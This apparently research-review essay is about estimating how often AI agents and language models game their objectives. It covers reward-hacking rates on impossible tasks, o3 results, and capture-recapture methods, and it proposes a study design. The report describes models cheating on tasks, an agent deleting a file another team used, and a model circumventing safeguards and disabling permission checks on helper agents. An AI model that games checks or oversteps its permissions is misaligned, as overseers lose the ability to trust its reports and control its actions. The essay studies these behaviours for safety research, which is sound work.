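Twenty-five scenarios with five repeats would make 125 runs per model, and 0.8 percent of 125 is one run. Some of the other percentages don't come out to a whole number of runs, so Gray Swan may have excluded or weighted some. With so few runs, the true rate for GPT-6.2 Astra could plausibly be as high as 4.4 percent, so its lead over the two Claude models may be luck. The gap between these three models and Gemini 3.8 Flash is far too large to be luck.

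Gray Swan's definition is also broader than most. It covers both tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. Faisal gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up storage and deleted a large file another team was still using. Some researchers would call this carelessness rather than gaming.

Developers also publish rates, often for tasks with no honest solution. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, gives the model's cheating rate on impossible programming problems as 37.5 percent, or 20 percent when it was told not to cheat. The older Claude Opus 4.6 cheated on 45 percent of these problems, or 37.5 percent with the instruction. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with a similar instruction (31.6 percent) than without one (24 percent).

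Monitoring of actual use gives far lower figures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1 worked around safeguards, or launched helper agents with permission checks disabled, in fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions inside the company. This behaviour is related to gaming but distinct from it, since the model was trying to finish the user's task. A completion is also only a single response, and an agent may need hundreds of them for one task. If a task takes 200 completions, a rate of 0.01 percent per completion could affect up to 2 percent of tasks.

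### From transcripts back to boats and robots

The results for o3 show how little a percentage means without the test that produced it.

| Test of o3 | Rate of gaming |
|---|---|
| All of METR's task attempts | About 1% |
| Planted loopholes, average of four kinds | 16% |
| METR's graphics-chip task | 21% |
| RE-Bench as a whole | 30% |
| Student rerun of one RE-Bench task | 100% |

Since the rate for one model can vary this much, these figures can't be used to estimate the rate among game-playing agents or simulated robots. A language model may also recognise a scoring function the first time it sees one, because it learned about programming before the test, whereas an agent learning to steer a boat has to find an exploit by chance. Most tests of language models use a finished model, so their runs are more like repeated episodes from one trained network than like separate training runs.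 Adding a sentence to the instructions can make a language model behave better, but an agent that sees only joint angles receives no instructions.

The methods transfer much better. A robotics team could save episodes from every training run, including those it abandons, and report how many it checked. Reporting only on policies good enough to publish is like judging only the attempts that passed. Classical agents leave no written reasoning, but a simulator can record every position, force and reward, which is often enough to check an episode automatically for a known exploit.

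Researchers could also plant flaws in simulators. For example, they could add a patch of floor that gives a walking robot extra speed, and have the simulator log every step on it. They would then know which episodes contained the exploit, and could show recordings to people who didn't know about the patch. If those people spotted 12 of 40 exploited episodes, their sensitivity to that exploit would be about 30 percent. Recordings of normal walking would show how often they raised false alarms.

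## Can the unrecorded cases be estimated?

Planting exploits in simulators would show how often people miss gaming from now on, but it can't recover the cases that researchers have already seen, fixed and forgotten. Other fields do estimate unrecorded cases, such as fish that ecologists never caught and infections that no doctor saw. But their methods need more than a list of cases, and the published record of gaming is mostly a list.

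### Three cases, two explanations

Suppose a list contains three cases of gaming from one year's simulated-robot projects. The other numbers in this table are invented too.

| | Common gaming, few reports | Rare gaming, many reports |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share with gaming | 30% | 0.6% |
| Cases | 300 | 6 |
| Share of cases that reach the list | 1% | 50% |
| Cases on the list | 3 | 3 |

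Gaming is 50 times as common in the first column as in the second, yet the list is the same. In both columns,

cases on the list = projects × share with gaming × share that reach the list

and the list supplies only the left-hand side. A longer list wouldn't help. With 100,000 projects, both columns would produce 300 listed cases.

The percentages that researchers have measured cannot be multiplied together to estimate the unrecorded cases, because they do not describe successive steps in one population. Seven of nine published driving rewards failed the crash test, training exploited five of Pan and colleagues' nine planted flaws, and seven of 24 practitioners had closed a loophole in their latest reward function. The first figure covers tuned rewards, and the second covers planted flaws. The third is a share of people, and it already combines the chances that a flaw existed, that training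 exploited it and that somebody noticed. Multiplying made sense in the salmonella study because each percentage applied to the cases left after the previous step.

Multiplying the two rates can give a wrong estimate even when every study is accurate, as another invented example shows. Of 100 projects, 50 start with flawed reward functions, and agents exploit 25 of these during training. The teams fix those 25 without adding new flaws, and all 100 projects are published. An auditor finds that 25 percent of the published reward functions are flawed, and a laboratory that plants similar flaws finds that agents exploit half of them. Multiplying these rates gives 12.5 percent, but gaming occurred in 25 percent of the projects during training and in none of the published agents.

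### Estimating a total from two lists

Capture–recapture estimates a hidden total from the overlap between two incomplete counts. For example, a biologist nets 50 fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. A second netting brings up 30 fish, 15 of them marked. Since half of the second catch is marked, the 50 marked fish are probably about half of the lake's fish, for a total of about 100.

The same calculation works for two lists of cases:

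estimated total = (cases on list A × cases on list B) / cases on both

*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* applied this formula to two separate records of deaths. If one list of gaming cases had 50 entries, another had 30, and 15 cases were on both, the formula would give an estimate of 50 × 30 / 15 = 100 cases in all. The lists would contain 65 different cases, so an estimated 35 would be on neither.

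Copying entries from one list to the other lowers the estimate without changing the true number of cases. If the second collector had copied ten entries from the first list instead of including ten that nobody else had found, the lists would still have 50 and 30 entries, but they would share 25, and the estimate would fall to 60. If the collector had added the ten copied entries to the original 30, the estimate would be 50 × 40 / 25 = 80.

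Copying also makes the wrong estimate look more precise. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives a version of the formula adjusted for small numbers. With 15 shared cases, the estimated total is 98, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 71 to 125. With 25 shared cases, the estimate falls to 60 and the interval narrows to about 53 to 66.

The method depends on four conditions. The population must stay the same while people compile the lists, and it must be possible to tell when two entries describe the same case. The lists must be independent of each other, and every case must have the same chance of getting onto each list.

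### Trying it on the gaming lists

The lists of gaming examples don't fully meet any of the four conditions. New cases keep occurring, and collectors divide up old ones differently. Krakovna's spreadsheet, for example, has separate entries for Karl Sims's creatures that fell over, clapped and twitched. The worst problem is that the collectors took cases from one another.

Applying the formula despite this gives an implausibly low estimate. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the stored copy of Krakovna's spreadsheet, has about 25 entries that involve artificial evolution, and the collection by Lehman and colleagues contains about 20 evolutionary exploits. At least 15 are in both: the 14 that the spreadsheet traces to the collection, plus the Qbert bug, which it credits to someone else. The estimate is therefore 25 × 20 / 15, or about 33 cases. The two sources already contain about 30 different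 cases, so only about three evolutionary exploits from the field's entire history would be missing from both.

*Recapture or Precapture?* (Jones, Hickman and colleagues, 2014) describes this problem and calls cases that pass directly from one list to another "precaptured". They are like fish that the biologist kept from the first net and tipped into the second. Counting those fish again would not help to estimate how many remained in the lake. Jones and colleagues simulated a population of 200,000 people in which some members of two lists were passed on to a third. A model that treated the lists as independent estimated the population at about 154,000.

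One could try to correct for the copying by removing the 14 entries that came from the collection. That leaves 11 evolutionary entries in the spreadsheet, of which only the Qbert bug is also in the collection, so the estimate rises to 11 × 20 / 1 = 220. But some of the 14 would probably have reached Krakovna by another route. If one would have, the estimate is 120, and if four would have, it is 60. Nobody knows how many would have, and even if somebody did, an estimate based on one or two shared cases would be very uncertain.

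### Famous cases

Collectors who never copied from each other would still tend to find the same famous cases. Cancer registries have a similar problem. *Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) cites a warning that when death certificates are combined with hospital discharge records, severe cases are more likely to appear in both. This overlap makes the lists look more complete than they are.

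In an invented example, there are 20 famous exploits that every collector finds and 400 dull ones that each collector has a 5 percent chance of finding. Two collectors working separately would each list about 40 exploits, 20 famous and about 20 dull. Their lists would share about 21, the 20 famous ones and about one dull one. The formula gives 40 × 40 / 21, or about 76 exploits, while the true total is 420.

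Even lists that different institutions keep for different purposes may not be independent. *Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury* combined a French hospital's administrative records with the national database of suspected drug reactions, after checking six conditions. But *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* points out that the hospital doctors whose diagnoses go into the administrative records often also report to the other sources. It recommends at least three sources, so that researchers can check whether any two depend on each other.

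Even with a third list, the estimate depends heavily on the model's assumptions. Jones and colleagues sorted 192,551 problem drug users in England into seven groups, according to which records of treatment, arrest or probation they appeared in for 2009–2010. To estimate the eighth group, those in none of the records, a model must assume how appearing in one record affects the chance of appearing in another. Four models with different assumptions matched all seven groups perfectly, yet their estimates of the total ranged from 288,000 to 927,000. Experts considered the highest figure infeasible because of other evidence, such as surveys and drug-related deaths. There is hardly any such evidence to rule out a high or low figure for gaming.

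Aleshin-Guendel, Sadinle and Wakefield (2021) show in *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* that every capture–recapture estimate relies on an assumption about how the cases on the lists relate to those on none, which can't be tested from the lists themselves. They write that no estimate should be produced if nobody can justify such an assumption, which is good advice for the current lists of gaming examples. Even a successful estimate wouldn't give a base rate, because it would count cases of gaming but not the number of projects. It would also leave out any exploit that had no chance of being listed, such as one that nobody noticed.

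### How many drug reactions go unreported?

Medicine has a voluntary reporting system that resembles Krakovna's submission form. When a patient has a bad reaction to a drug, a doctor can report it to a regional or national authority, but many don't. The comparison is useful because researchers have looked for the reactions directly and measured how many go unreported.

*Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), a systematic review, covered 37 such studies from 12 countries. It compared the number of reactions each study found through intensive data collection with the number reported to the authorities. In the median study, 94 percent of the reactions went unreported, which is about one report for every 17 reactions. The middle half of the studies ranged from 82 to 98 percent, or from one report for every five or six reactions to one for every 50.

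Even serious reactions usually went unreported. In 19 studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median under-reporting rate was 85 percent. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* gives the example of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening condition in which large areas of skin die and peel off. Canada had 674 episodes over six years, and only 4 percent were reported to the national programme. But at one Australian centre, 71.6 percent of 81 patients with severe skin reactions had a report. Doctors there may have been more conscientious or better organised.

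Medical journals also omit side effects that researchers recorded. *Side effects are under-reported in peer reviewed journals* (Wise, 2016) describes a review of studies that compared published articles on drug trials with unpublished documents on the same trials. A median of 46 percent of the published documents contained information on adverse events, compared with 95 percent of the unpublished ones. A robotics paper that prints the final reward function but not the versions that failed makes a similar omission.

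The 94 percent figure for drug reactions should not be applied to gaming. Doctors have an official place to send reports and can put a patient at risk by staying silent, while a researcher whose simulated robot falls over has no duty to tell anyone and no obvious place to do it. That suggests gaming is reported even less often, but a funny exploit can also bring a researcher brief fame, an incentive doctors lack. The figure is not settled for drugs either. After two decades of further work, *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* still calls the extent of under-reporting unknown and notes that it may differ between drugs. The same method can still be used for gaming, by searching everyone in a defined group for cases and then counting how many were reported.

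### Does the record show too little gaming or too much?

One informed reading of the record is that it misses nearly all routine gaming. Lehman and colleagues write that many researchers in their field could supply examples, most of them unpublished. Researchers who design rewards by trial and error also remove exploits before anyone writes a paper. Knox and colleagues suspect that papers that omit details of the reward have more problems with it, though they haven't tested this. The best numerical evidence is Booth and colleagues' survey of practitioners.

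This evidence supports the claim that most cases go unrecorded more strongly than it supports the claim that gaming is frequent. A researcher who has seen one exploit in 200 experiments, a rate of 0.5 percent, can still supply an example. Some of the loopholes in the survey may also have been trivial.

Collections of examples may instead make gaming seem more typical than it is. The examples that Krakovna and colleagues collected are all cases in which something had gone wrong, and nobody keeps a list of the agents that did as their designers wished. Publications also repeat the same few examples, which can make gaming seem more frequent to someone who reads several of them. CSET's *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, a brief from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, uses the boat and the tic-tac-toe program. Rogero takes three early examples, including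 the boat, from the 2020 DeepMind post.

Retelling can also make a deliberate demonstration sound like an accident. Gwern found a writer warning about a neural network that had supposedly learned to tell wolves from dogs by looking for snow. The researchers had trained the bad network on purpose, to test whether people could spot the fault. Writers could easily mistake the flaws planted in gaming experiments for accidents too.

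Gwern thinks the tank story exaggerates a real problem, and argues that if biased training data often ruined working systems, people would have plenty of true examples and wouldn't need a legend. This argument is reasonable for training data, but it is weaker evidence that gaming is rare, because there are dozens of true examples of gaming. Gwern also considers badly chosen objectives far more common than seriously biased data. A legend can also lead people to underestimate a problem. After hearing the tank story for years, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich discovered that his own insect classifier was using the bubbles in the alcohol around the specimens, because his students had photographed one species at a time.

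The two readings are compatible because one is about how many cases the record misses and the other is about the impression given by the cases it contains. Suppose that in 10,000 projects, the agent games its reward in some dull way in 2,000 and in a spectacular way in another 40. If 1 percent of the dull cases and half of the spectacular ones are recorded, the record misses 2,000 of the 2,040 cases, and half of the cases it contains are spectacular.

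| | Real cases | Recorded cases |
|---|---|---|
| Dull | 2,000 | 20 |
| Spectacular | 40 | 20 |
| Total | 2,040 | 40 |

In this invented example, the record omits 98 percent of the gaming cases and all 7,960 projects in which nothing went wrong. Spectacular exploits make up half of the recorded cases but only 2 percent of all cases. A reader would be badly mistaken to expect a typical project to end like the boat race, or to conclude that gaming happened only 40 times. With different invented numbers, either mistake could be much larger than the other. Finding out which is larger in practice requires data on projects that were not selected for their results.

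### A study that would give a rate

Such a study would have to choose projects before anyone knows how they will turn out. Researchers could ask a set of laboratories to register every new project that trains an agent in a simulator, then draw a random sample of them. Sampling published papers would be easier but would miss projects that people abandoned, perhaps because of gaming.

For each project in the sample, software would save every version of the reward function, along with the training settings and a one-line reason for each change. A reason such as "Robot was walking on its knees" takes a few seconds to type when the change is made, and the team may not be able to remember it a year later. Before training starts, someone outside the team would write down what the agent is supposed to achieve and how to measure it without using the reward. For a walking robot, the measure could be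 the share of a course it covers upright without its feet striking the ground harder than a set limit. The team would not train on this measure.

The study's staff would then retrain an agent on each saved version, say five times with different random seeds. This would catch exploits that the team avoided by luck. It would also help separate penalties that stopped an exploit from those added as a precaution.

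Next, reviewers would watch recordings without knowing the reward, the score or which version they were seeing. Six clips from each of the five runs would give 30 per version, and a 96 percent chance of including an exploit that occurs in a tenth of episodes. Mixing in clips with known exploits, and others known to be clean, would show how often reviewers make mistakes. The study could count a reward function as gamed if at least one run earned a high reward but failed on the outside measure, and reviewers could see how it had earned the reward. This rule would exclude agents that had learned nothing. Exploits invisible on video would need a separate count, based on the outside measure alone.

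The number of projects depends on how precise the answer should be. For a simple random sample,

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / d²

where p is the expected rate and d is the acceptable error on either side. If gaming occurs in about 20 percent of projects and an error of 5 percentage points is acceptable, n = 3.84 × 0.2 × 0.8 / 0.05², or 246 projects. If the rate is nearer 5 percent, an error of 5 points would be useless, and narrowing it to 2 points takes 457.

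Projects from the same laboratory share code and habits, so they provide less information than the same number of unrelated projects. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of projects sampled per laboratory and ρ measures how alike a laboratory's projects are, from 0 to 1. With ten projects per laboratory and a guessed ρ of 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the required sample rises from 246 projects to 468, drawn from 47 laboratories.

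If each project goes through four versions of its reward function, the staff would have to do 468 × 4 × 5 = 9,360 training runs. That is realistic for small simulated robots but probably not for the most expensive projects. The reviewers would have to watch about 56,000 one-minute clips, or 936 hours of video. Retraining only a random quarter of the projects would cut both figures by three quarters but double the margin of error on any result that depends on retraining.

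Two years later, the researchers could search papers, release notes and public lists for each case they had found. If agents gamed their objectives in 20 percent of the projects, there would be about 94 such projects. If people reported gaming as rarely as doctors report drug reactions, the search would find about six of them, and the true share reported could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13 percent. That range is wide, but the percentages could validly be multiplied because they would all describe the same projects.

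The hardest part of the study would be getting laboratories to take part. Companies would worry about secrecy, and teams that had just had an embarrassing failure might be the least willing to join. Inviting more laboratories would replace those that refused, but it wouldn't correct any bias caused by the refusals. People who know that software is recording their mistakes may also write their reward functions more carefully than usual. A single large laboratory could avoid most of the negotiation by running the study on its own projects. The result would apply only to that laboratory, but it wouldn't depend on anyone finding a case interesting enough to report.
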